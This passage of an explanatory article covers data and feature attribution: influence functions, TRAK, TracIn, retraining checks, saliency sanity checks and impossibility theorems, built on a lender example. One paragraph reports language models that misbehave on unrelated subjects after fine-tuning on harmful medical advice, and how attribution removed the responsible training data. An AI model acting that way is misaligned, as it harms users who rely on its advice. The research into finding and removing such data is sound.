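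Cara's debts are closest to the applicant's, but her influence on the prediction is zero. The model already fits her exactly, so training without her would not change the prediction. A list of the borrowers most similar to the applicant can therefore miss the ones who influenced it.

### Without the curvature

A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. The cheapest way around this is to replace it with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared-error loss on $z$ is $-e_z \nabla f(x_z)$, where $e_z$ is the target minus the output, so the estimate becomes

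$$-\frac{1}{n}\, e_z\, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x_z) = -\frac{1}{n}\, e_z\, \Theta(x, x_z)$$

This is the neural tangent kernel again, multiplied by the remaining error on the training example. Researchers often explain the loss on a test case $z'$ instead of the model's output. They then take the dot product of the test and training loss gradients, which is $e_{z'}\, e_z\, \Theta(x_{z'}, x_z)$.

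For Ben, the shortcut gives −1, twice the estimate with curvature. With a single weight, only the scale is wrong, but with many weights the ranking can change too. When Koh and Liang dropped the curvature from a simple model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of the right digit appeared to help, but many of them turned out to be harmful when the curvature was included.

### Where networks break the assumptions

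The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, that it curves upwards in every direction, and that training reached its minimum. A network's loss usually has flat or downward-curving directions, so $H$ may have no inverse, and developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Analysts add a damping term, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward-curving directions.

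These repairs make the formula computable, but they change what it estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) named the new target the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what happens when one changes the finished network's loss on one example while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to their original values. A borrower who asks what the lender's model would have predicted without Ben's record is asking about a different network, one trained without that record. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the reasons for the gap: damping, incomplete training, and random starting weights, which can affect a retrained network more than the missing example does.

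Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for an image network whose training had not converged. However, the network had only 2,616 weights, and they started retraining from its trained weights, which avoided most of the randomness of starting from scratch.

### Checking against retraining

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score, which is now the usual test. The tester draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a network on each, and records the output for one test case. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

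In the lender's case, each borrower's score is how much the prediction would fall if that borrower were left out of the training data. Ana's score is −0.5, Ben's is 0.5 and Cara's is 0.

| Borrowers used for training | Sum of scores | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0 | 6.0 |
| Ana and Cara | −0.5 | 5.4 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.5 | 6.6 |

Both columns have the same order, so the datamodeling score is a perfect 1, even though the individual estimates were slightly off.

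TRAK, the method Park and colleagues tested this way, treats the finished network as a linear model whose inputs are its own gradients, as the tangent kernel does. It compresses each gradient $\nabla f$ into a shorter list $\phi$ by random projection. It then applies a classic formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression:

$$\tau_i = \phi(x)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(x_i)\, (1 - p_i)$$

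where $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer for example $i$. The matrix $\Phi^\top \Phi$ stands in for the curvature, and $1 - p_i$ for the remaining error. Finally, TRAK averages over several networks trained on random parts of the data and sets small scores to zero.

Park and colleagues found TRAK about as accurate as methods that retrain thousands of networks, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But its datamodeling score, which measures how well it predicts the outputs of networks retrained on subsets of the data, was only about 0.36 on the CIFAR-10 photographs when it used 100 networks. They also averaged the actual outputs over five networks per subset to reduce random variation. A lender makes its decision with one network, and scores for the training data can't explain a difference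 caused by that network's random starting weights.

An attribution method's performance also depends on its settings. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tripled the datamodeling score of one influence-function method just by raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01. The best settings differed between datasets, and finding them by this score requires the retraining that attribution is supposed to avoid. They propose a way to choose the damping without retraining, which should help, but an auditor still needs to report the value she chose.

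### Following one training run

Trajectory-based methods address a specific run. The simplest, TracIn, compares loss gradients at saved checkpoints $\theta_t$ and adds up the results, weighted by the step size $\eta_t$:

$$\tau(z, z') = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

This is close to the sum over training from which Domingos built his path kernel. It ignores the way a change at one step alters every later step. A more careful method removes $z$ from the step $s$ at which the network saw it and passes the effect through the rest of training:

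$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(z', \theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

Each factor in the product carries the change through one later step, and $\theta_T$ is the finished network. Researchers can check the estimate by repeating the same run without $z$ at that step.

Deng, Hu and colleagues compared estimated and true effects of training data in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026) and separated three sources of error. The formula may assume the wrong training procedure, it approximates each change by a straight line, and rounding and hardware add a little noise. In the most serious mismatch, existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, while most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. The table shows rank correlations between estimated and true effects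 before and after they corrected the formula.

| Network | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Modelling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
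| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped everywhere, but accuracy still depended on the learning rate, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse. Errors also build up over later steps, so estimates are least reliable for examples the network saw early. A developer can get good estimates by recording a short fine-tuning run with small steps, but probably can't get them for examples from the start of a long run.

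### Do influential sentences contain what the model learned?

For language models, a list of influential documents is hard to judge by eye. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) reports a controlled test. The researchers picked a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained the property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences near the top. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the rankings covered samples of about 5 million sentences.

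The three methods compared differ in how they treat the curvature: GradSim leaves it out, TrackStar estimates it from the gradients themselves, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. In the large majority of combinations, sentences with the property scored higher on average than sentences without it. The ten highest-scoring sentences were much less consistent. For the largest model, up to 86 percent of them contained the target construction in tests of phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30 percent did in tests of reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the best figures were 35 percent on a general corpus and 26 percent on Wikipedia. K-FAC was best on grammar, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest overall.

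Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it can help a model learn that "boy" goes with "his". The lists for facts are harder to defend. In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. Overlapping with these groups, 22 percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on a scaling step that favours very short texts.

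These percentages are not error rates, because a sentence without the target property may still have influenced the model. Checking whether it did would require retraining the model without the retrieved sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential sentences that lacked the target construction lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Their own results come from small models, each trained once. The fact test was also weaker than the grammar test, since removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 points.

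The difficulty remains in larger models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found a document supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

### Is keyword search just as good?

BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, yet it is often better than attribution at finding documents that state a fact. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, it found sentences with reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other properties.

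The documents that state a fact may not be the ones a model learned it from. On a benchmark of facts that a language model had learned during fine-tuning, Park and colleagues measured how high different methods ranked the documents stating the right fact. BM25, a keyword search method, scored 0.77 out of 1, while the attribution methods TRAK and TracIn scored 0.42 and 0.09. The researchers then deleted the documents each method had picked and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 34 percent without TRAK's documents, 10 percent without BM25's, and 12 percent without the documents that stated the facts. A model might learn to call someone from Korea "Korean" from a sentence about Bulgarians, for example. A reader can therefore use keyword search to check whether a source supports an answer, but finding where the answer came from requires analyzing the model.

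Published comparisons have reached opposite conclusions about which method retrieves better. Yu, Wang and colleagues pointed out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026) that these comparisons differ in too many ways to show why. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, which it could have learned only from their documents, and varied one condition at a time. TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but fewer than 10 percent when there were 50 differently worded ones. EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent under the same change. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to nearly zero. BM25 continued to perform well, partly because each invented fact contained distinctive words.

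Much of the problem comes from the remaining error, the same term that gave Cara no influence. When a model predicts a word confidently, the usual loss gradient for that word is close to zero, even if the word states the fact in question. The document's score then mostly reflects irrelevant words. Yu and colleagues removed the factor that shrinks the contribution of confidently predicted words and averaged only the highest-scoring words in each document. The share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

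Removing the factor also improved the retraining results on the benchmark that Park and colleagues had used. Deleting the documents picked by the corrected version of TRAK cut accuracy by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent when Yu and colleagues ran the standard version. This suggests that the correction helps find documents that actually affect the model, not just ones that look right. It also shows that a list of "influential" documents can depend heavily on a technical choice that its reader never sees.

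The choice of method matters even more. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, produced rankings that agreed moderately. Agreement was low between methods that use different kinds, and it depended on the task.

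### Examples that act together

All the scores so far estimate a group's effect by adding up the scores of its examples, as if each example had a separate effect. Suppose Ben's record appears twice in a large dataset and either copy is enough to teach the network a pattern. Leaving out one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy gets a score near zero, even though deleting both would remove the pattern.

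*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, from February 2026, addresses this problem for whole training tasks. It describes each training set by a list $s$ of ones and zeros, showing which tasks it includes, and fits a kernel machine that predicts performance from the list:

$$g(s) = \sum_j \theta_j \exp\!\big(-\gamma\, \lVert s - s^{(j)} \rVert^2\big)$$

where the $s^{(j)}$ are sampled combinations of tasks. The kernel here compares training sets, whereas the tangent kernel compares individual inputs. This allows two tasks to have an effect together that neither has alone. The paper also proves that the simpler additive model gives nearly the same scores as influence functions when such interactions are small. In a simple classification problem, both had correlations of about 0.97 with actual leave-one-out effects. Across harder problems, the kernel version's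 correlation with those effects was 25 percent higher than that of additive surrogates and influence functions. A developer deciding which datasets to combine could use this, because she has dozens of options to compare instead of millions of records.

### Repairing data

Attribution is most useful to developers, who can act on a list of suspect examples and then check the result. Koh and Liang mislabelled 10 percent of the emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a person checking the most influential emails first. This repaired the filter faster than checking emails at random or starting with those the model fitted worst.

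Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, studied a more serious fault. A language model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can misbehave on unrelated subjects. They mixed bad examples with good ones, scored each for its influence on the unwanted behavior, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. The behavior decreased substantially in every setting. Their best method measured influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil", because measuring influence on a single answer tends to favor examples with similar wording. An approximation that only compares activations with that direction was 20 times faster and often competitive.

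Developers need more than one tool to find contamination, meaning material that should not have been in the training data. Keyword search is the first step for copied exam questions or leaked documents. Attribution is worth the effort when the harmful examples share no words with the output, much as the trace NTK flagged images with a planted yellow square. In either case, the developer should retrain without the suspected examples before concluding that they caused the output.

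Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. In a speed test for *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion weights using four graphics processors, although each run scored only 512 training passages. Outside auditors also need the weights and the training data, and developers of commercial models rarely release both.

### What a refused applicant could do with it

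The applicant is in a much weaker position than the developer. As with the kernel surrogates, the influence may be spread over so many borrowers that she has no single record to dispute. If the lender named Ben, she would learn that his record raised her predicted missed payments, but not whether his income, his postcode or something else connected his record to hers. The lender would probably have to keep his details confidential anyway. With a datamodeling score of 0.36, or two methods that rank the records differently, she could not be confident that Ben was the right person to name.

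She would have a stronger case if the lender's model had learned about people like her from very few examples. Koh and Liang created such a situation with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from about 20,000 training records, leaving four, of whom three had returned. The model then misclassified many children. The cause was not obvious from its coefficients, because 14 other features had larger ones than the feature marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model was a logistic regression, for which influence functions work well, and the result might be less clear for a neural network. Still, a parent told that a prediction rested largely on four other children would have a good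 reason to ask a doctor to disregard it.

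## Do attributions match what the network computes?

Koh and Liang knew why their model misclassified the child because they had removed most of the other children from the data. An ordinary prediction has no known cause to check the explanation against. Researchers therefore test feature attributions indirectly, usually by changing the network or its inputs in a way that should have a predictable effect if the attribution is faithful.

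### Scrambling the weights

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and recalculated the heatmap, a picture of each pixel's score. A heatmap that hardly changes can't reflect what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, failed because its maps still outlined the objects in the image. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

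Critics later disputed how much a failure proves. The result depends on how one measures the similarity of two heatmaps and whether one ignores the signs of the scores. Scrambling only the last layers leaves the early ones intact, and these still respond strongly to the same edges. Gradient times input has a similar problem because every black pixel scores zero, so a bright object on a black background stays visible whatever the weights are.

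Failing this check can raise suspicion about a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method is faithful. A formula that used the weights to generate random scores would pass, because its map would change after every scramble, but the map would explain nothing.

### Deleting the top features

The most common test removes features in the order of their scores and records how the output changes. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring features first should change the output much more than removing the lowest-scoring ones first. An insertion test instead starts from a blank input and adds the highest-scoring features first.

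Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, summarise the difference between the two orders of removal in one number:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{A_k^{\text{low}} - A_k^{\text{top}}}{A - A_0}$$

Here $A$ is the network's normal accuracy and $A_0$ is its accuracy with every feature removed. At step $k$, $A_k^{\text{top}}$ is the accuracy without the highest-scoring features, and $A_k^{\text{low}}$ is the accuracy without the same number of lowest-scoring ones. Suppose a network's accuracy is normally 90 percent, and 10 percent with every feature removed. If it is 50 percent without the top fifth of the features and 80 percent without the bottom fifth, the separation at that step is (80 − 50)/(90 − 10), or 0.375. A random ranking should give a separation of zero.

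Testers can't remove a pixel from an image, so they usually paint it black. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that tells black cats from white cats. Painting the most important parts of a black cat black removes nothing and may even make the network more confident, so a perfectly faithful heatmap would fail the test.

A half-black photograph is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may drop because the picture is strange, whether or not the missing part mattered. Zhu and colleagues ran a standard detector of unusual inputs on such pictures. Given one edited and one normal image, it scored the edited one as more unusual about 90 percent of the time.

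*ICE* (2026) addresses this problem for text by also deleting random words and comparing the results. If deleting the highlighted words lowers the network's confidence by 40 points and deleting equally many random words lowers it by 35, the choice of words accounts for only 5 points. The comparison can also reveal an attribution method that does worse than random choice, which the usual test can't.

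A good deletion score can come from something that was never meant as an explanation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and Wang, who optimized the score directly by searching for the order of deletions that changes the prediction most. Such an order shows how to change a prediction quickly, but it need not show how the network made it.

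### Two alternatives to painting pixels black

Hsieh and colleagues test heatmaps with a method they call adversarial information masking (AIM), which replaces only the selected features with values from an adversarial copy of the input. They make the copy by repeatedly nudging every feature in the direction that increases the network's error, within a limit just large enough to bring accuracy down to about chance.

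Tests on images, audio and recordings of brain activity compared AIM with zeros and with interpolation, which fills a gap from neighbouring values. The table gives the average separation for some of the attributions. A spectrogram is a picture of a sound's frequencies over time.

| Data | Attribution | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
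| Images | Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Images | Random ranking | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Spectrograms | Gradient | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Spectrograms | Gradient, ignoring signs | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Spectrograms | Random ranking | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

On images, the best-scoring method is Grad-CAM with interpolation and SmoothGrad-CAM++, a variant that averages over noisy copies of the image, with AIM. But the gap between them under AIM is only 0.005, far smaller than the variation between datasets and networks. The results change much more on spectrograms, where the plain gradient is among the best methods with interpolation but no better than a random ranking with AIM.

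The signs of the scores probably explain much of this. AIM moves every feature in whichever direction hurts the prediction, so a feature with a large negative gradient can do as much damage as one with a large positive gradient. A ranking by signed scores puts these features at opposite ends, so removing features from either end does about the same harm. AIM also uses gradients to find its replacement values, so I expect it to favour maps that show the size of the gradient. I don't think the zero proves that the signed gradient misrepresents the network.

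With a good replacement value, the attribution methods should also rank in the same order whether testers remove the top or the bottom features first. AIM did best on this check in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature. But on the ImageNet photographs, interpolation did best with all three networks. When zeros replaced the removed features, the two ImageNet rankings had correlations between −0.31 and −0.62, so methods that ranked high in one test tended to rank low in the other.

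Zhu and colleagues fill the gaps with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Their method, FUD, keeps the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, puts random noise everywhere else, and then changes the noise step by step in the direction

$$\nabla_x \log P(x) - \nabla_x \log P(y \mid x)$$

The first term makes the picture more realistic. The second, used only near the end, moves the picture away from the predicted class $y$ so that the generator doesn't fill the gap with a new cat. After each step, the program restores the pixels it has to keep. An attribution does well if the network's confidence stays high when only the attribution's top pixels remain.

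FUD ranked eleven attribution methods quite differently from the insertion test. Iterative search attribution fell from first to tenth, integrated gradients rose from seventh to third, and a version of integrated gradients that takes its baseline from a nearby decision boundary rose from fifth to first. Zhu and several of the same colleagues had invented iterative search attribution, so the new ranking did not promote their own earlier method.

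The filled pictures are more natural, though by less than the comparison with black pixels suggests. On ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the detector picked out FUD's pictures 69 percent of the time and those of ROAD, an interpolation method from 2022, 71 percent of the time. Neither the AIM paper nor the FUD paper checked its rankings on a network whose reasoning was already known. Integrated gradients beat the plain gradient on images in both papers' comparisons, but FUD's did not include Grad-CAM.

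### Removing features and retraining

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the top-scoring features from all the data and trains a new network on what is left, so the network is trained on the same kind of incomplete input it is tested on. If the new network is still accurate, the attribution counts as poor. Many popular methods did no better than deleting features at random.

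A faithful attribution can fail this test because the new network may learn from features that the old one ignored. Suppose a bank's network uses only overdrafts, and customers with overdrafts always have missed payments too. A faithful attribution assigns all the importance to overdrafts. When the bank deletes the overdraft data and trains a new network, that network uses missed payments and is just as accurate.

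Cai and colleagues identify another fault involving signs. Suppose a network's raw scores for "kite" and "parachute" are 2 and 0, so the probability of a kite is 88 percent. A patch of the picture that adds 1 to "kite" and 3 to "parachute" brings both scores to 3 and lowers the probability of a kite to 50 percent. The patch therefore gets a negative attribution, although it shows part of the kite. ROAR first deletes the parts of the picture with the highest attributions, so it leaves this patch in, and the new network can still recognise the kite from it.

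Their alternative keeps the top-scoring features, deletes the rest, and retrains only the network's last layer. They compare the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing the features with the largest scores of either sign. A useless ranking gives an area of about zero between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet with ResNet50, integrated gradients scored 21.5 and the plain gradient 2.8. On Swin, a transformer network, integrated gradients scored 3.3, hardly better than random, but a version that averages over noisy copies scored 30.1.

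Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel out along the straight line that integrated gradients follow. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the two inputs are equal at every point on the line, so the gradient is always zero and both features get an attribution of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output.

Their test is partly circular. They expected on theoretical grounds that integrated gradients would do best, and they treat this result as a sign that the test works. They also delete features by setting them to the baseline that integrated gradients use, which gives that method an advantage. The failure on Swin is more convincing because it went against their expectations.

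### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid these problems by generating the data from a rule they wrote. In a May 2026 benchmark, Katakam created three artificial classification problems with 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the label. The label depended on weighted sums in the first problem, on a mixture of squares, waves and products in the second, and mostly on products of two features in the third. The table shows the percentage of the total score that each method gave to irrelevant features.

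| Method | Weighted sums | Mixed | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7 | 24 | 40 |
| Shapley values (approximate) | 16 | 41 | 50 |
| LIME | 17 | 62 | 63 |
| Integrated gradients | 25 | 45 | 53 |
| Gradient times input | 30 | 46 | 54 |
| Equal scores for all features | 75 | 75 | 70 |

All the methods did worse when features acted together. LIME's linear model suited the weighted sums but not the other two problems. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, had the best result on seven of nine measures. Katakam also used ROAR to test the methods on two real datasets, one about incomes and one about credit card defaults. All five methods scored within 0.01 of each other, and AGOP-IxG came last on the income data.

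The "right" scores in the artificial problems come from the rule that generated the labels, which may differ from what the network learned. Katakam added noise to the labels, and on the two harder problems the network fitted every training example, so it must have learned some of the noise, perhaps by using the irrelevant features. AGOP-IxG filters out directions to which the network is seldom sensitive. This could make it better at recovering the original rule but hide some of what the network does.

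*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead derives the reference scores for each case from how the model behaves when features change. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it requires choosing a definition of a feature's contribution. If occlusion is the reference, for example, correctly calculated Shapley values for the bank's customer would count as errors.

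### Favourite words and positions

Another approach is to train a network on data with no pattern to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained the language models BERT and ModernBERT on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. They recorded which token position each of six attribution methods scored highest. An unbiased method should give each position the highest score about 5 percent of the time.

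The plain gradient gave much higher scores to certain positions, especially the start of a sequence. For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, the distance of its scores from an even spread across positions was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients tended to give full stops higher scores than commas. Every method scored near zero on tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so these tests didn't detect the plain gradient's bias.

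Some of these preferences may come from the networks, since training on random labels can leave a network with arbitrary biases. But the methods also disagreed when applied to the same network. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the most biased method was also the one whose choice of positions differed most from the others, so an analyst could treat an outlier as a warning of bias. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that they are unbiased, because several use the same gradients and may share the same faults.

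Kamp and colleagues also tested the models on real English sentences, where both identified causal statements almost perfectly. They joined three causal sentences in every possible order, so each position should have contained the top-ranked word a third of the time. In BERT's explanations, that word was in the last sentence slightly more often. With BERT, LIME mostly highlighted causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken", while integrated gradients with ModernBERT also highlighted punctuation and topic words such as "temperature". The words LIME highlighted look more plausible, but they may not reflect the model's computation more faithfully.

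### Small changes to the input

If a photograph gets slightly brighter and the network still classifies it as a dog, one would expect the explanation to stay roughly the same. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) tested this on about 70,000 images from three collections by rotating them 15 degrees, shifting them 20 pixels, brightening them, adding noise or compressing them.

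One study compared explanations only when the predicted class stayed the same, because an explanation should change when the prediction does. Earlier benchmarks did not enforce this rule. Without it, up to 99 percent of the study's comparisons would have involved changed predictions.

That figure comes from shifting, brightening and compressing images from two datasets on which the researchers had not fine-tuned the networks. One dataset consisted of tiny images enlarged sevenfold. A network in normal use should change its predictions much less often. The published ImageNet figures are also inconsistent. One table reports that 63 percent of predictions stayed the same on average, but the highest values in another table would allow at most 41 percent. The argument for filtering doesn't depend on the exact number.

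Among the remaining pairs, Grad-CAM was the most stable of four methods on every network and dataset. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between pixel scores before and after a change was about 0.93 for Grad-CAM, 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.16 for LIME. For integrated gradients, the 100 highest-scoring values before and after the change overlapped by only 6 percent. An engineer who looks at individual pixels could therefore reach a different conclusion after a change that didn't affect the prediction.

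Much of Grad-CAM's stability comes from its coarse grid, which had only about 7 by 7 cells here. The comparison also understates stability on rotated and shifted images, because it matches the maps pixel by pixel and an explanation that correctly follows a moving object looks unstable. Stability doesn't imply faithfulness, since a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, for example by changing an image imperceptibly so that the heatmap changes but the prediction doesn't.

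### Smooth maps and close imitations

Gradient maps of images often look grainy, and many methods smooth them to make them easier to read. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the grain reflects what the network computes. The slope of a ReLU network's output changes abruptly as the input changes, and the gradient shows this accurately. A smoothed map is the gradient of a smoother function than the one the network computes.

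Smoothing a gradient can make it better at predicting the effect of large input changes but worse at predicting the effect of small ones. For example, the function $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ has gradients ranging from −9 to 11, while its smoothed gradient is close to 1. If $x$ rises by 1, the output rises by about 1, as the smoothed gradient predicts. If $x$ changes by 0.001, only the plain gradient gives a good estimate of the change in output.

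Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the graininess of an attribution map by its average spatial frequency, which is higher when scores change rapidly from pixel to pixel. They call the difference between a method's graininess and that of the plain gradient the explanation gap. On a small convolutional network, the plain gradient had a graininess of 0.390. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a graininess of 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The gap was 0.097 for Grad-CAM and 0.007 for integrated gradients.

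The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so this measure can't show whether the plain gradient is the right explanation. Two very different maps can also be equally grainy. More usefully, training a network with smoother neurons nearly halved the graininess of its plain gradient, to 0.202, without any smoothing afterwards. The researchers stopped training at preset accuracy levels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the smoother neurons might reduce accuracy.

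Surrogate models also explain a different function from the network's. A surrogate that closely matches its network may still be poor at the original task. In one 2025 experiment, a surrogate matched its network with a score of 0.92 out of 1 but predicted the real target less well. Suppose a lender's surrogate misses 8 percent of the variation in the network's output, and the network's own errors amount to another 5 percent. If the errors are unrelated, the surrogate's errors about real borrowers total 13 percent, more than twice the network's. The lender would have to test the surrogate on actual repayments before using it to make decisions.

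### Where attributions have passed

Attribution methods succeed most consistently when they identify regions of an image, rather than single pixels, in convolutional networks. In Hsieh and colleagues' tests on pets, everyday objects and brain scans, all four Grad-CAM-type methods had a higher average separation than every gradient method, whether the gaps were filled with adversarial values, interpolated values or zeros. A doctor could reasonably use such a map to see roughly which part of a scan influenced a convolutional network's output, but not to judge the exact edge of a tumour.

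On tabular data, attributions have done best when features contribute separately. In Katakam's tests on weighted sums, 92 percent of LIME's top five features were relevant, as were 80 percent of the top five chosen by approximate Shapley values. On the problem built from products, 37 percent of LIME's top five were relevant, compared with the 30 percent expected from picking features at random. A lender whose network combines income and debt in complicated ways can't assume that attributions will work as well as they did on simpler problems.

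These successes are averages over many cases in which the network was usually right, and Katakam excluded wrong predictions. The evidence is therefore weakest for wrong predictions, which is what a refused applicant may suspect hers to be. Her lender could at least test the attribution method by training a copy of the network on data in which an invented feature decides some of the outcomes, then checking whether the method identifies that feature in those cases. If it doesn't, the lender has little reason to trust it on her application.

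## What can an exactly computed attribution still not tell you?

Suppose the lender's attribution method does identify the invented feature, and a computer calculates every score exactly. Two theorems show that the lender still couldn't tell from the scores what would happen if an applicant changed something, or which features matter most when the lender could have trained many equally good networks.

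### Same score, opposite advice

Lenders A and B each score applicants on one feature, the credit they already have open, in tens of thousands of dollars. In A's model more credit always helps. In B's model some credit helps but too much hurts:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The baseline is a person with no open credit, for whom both models output 0. An applicant with 10,000 dollars of open credit ($x = 1$) scores 1 with both lenders. Because credit is the only feature, any complete attribution assigns it the whole difference, +1, in both models. Integrated gradients, for example, averages B's slope along the path from the baseline, which is 4 over the first half and −2 over the second, and gets 1. But if the applicant opens another 1,000 dollars of credit, her score rises to 1.1 with A and falls to 0.8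 with B.

Models can also behave identically near an applicant but get different attributions. Lender C's model outputs 3 for a person with no credit. Its output falls in a straight line to 0.8 at $x = 0.8$ and matches that of A's model from there on.

| Lender | Output at baseline | Applicant's output | Attribution | Output with 1,000 dollars more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1.1 |
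| B | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1.1 |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every complete and linear method, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, if the class of possible models is rich enough. (*PNAS* published the paper in January 2024.) They imagine a user who wants to know, for example, whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases near the input. She may use any rule that turns the attributions into an answer, even one that involves tossing a coin. Specificity is the rule's chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is its chance of recognising a falling one, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The theorem is

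$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who answers "rising" 70 percent of the time without looking at the model has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which already reaches this limit. Attributions can't improve on it. A and B both have an attribution of +1, so any rule based on attributions has to treat them alike, and its chance of being right about A equals its chance of being wrong about B.

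### Assumptions and proof

The theorem assumes that the baseline, or at least some of the baselines if there are several, lies outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behavior of interest near the input with a continuation made of two straight pieces elsewhere. Networks with a "max" in each neuron, like the bank's, can do this once they have a reasonable number of neurons.

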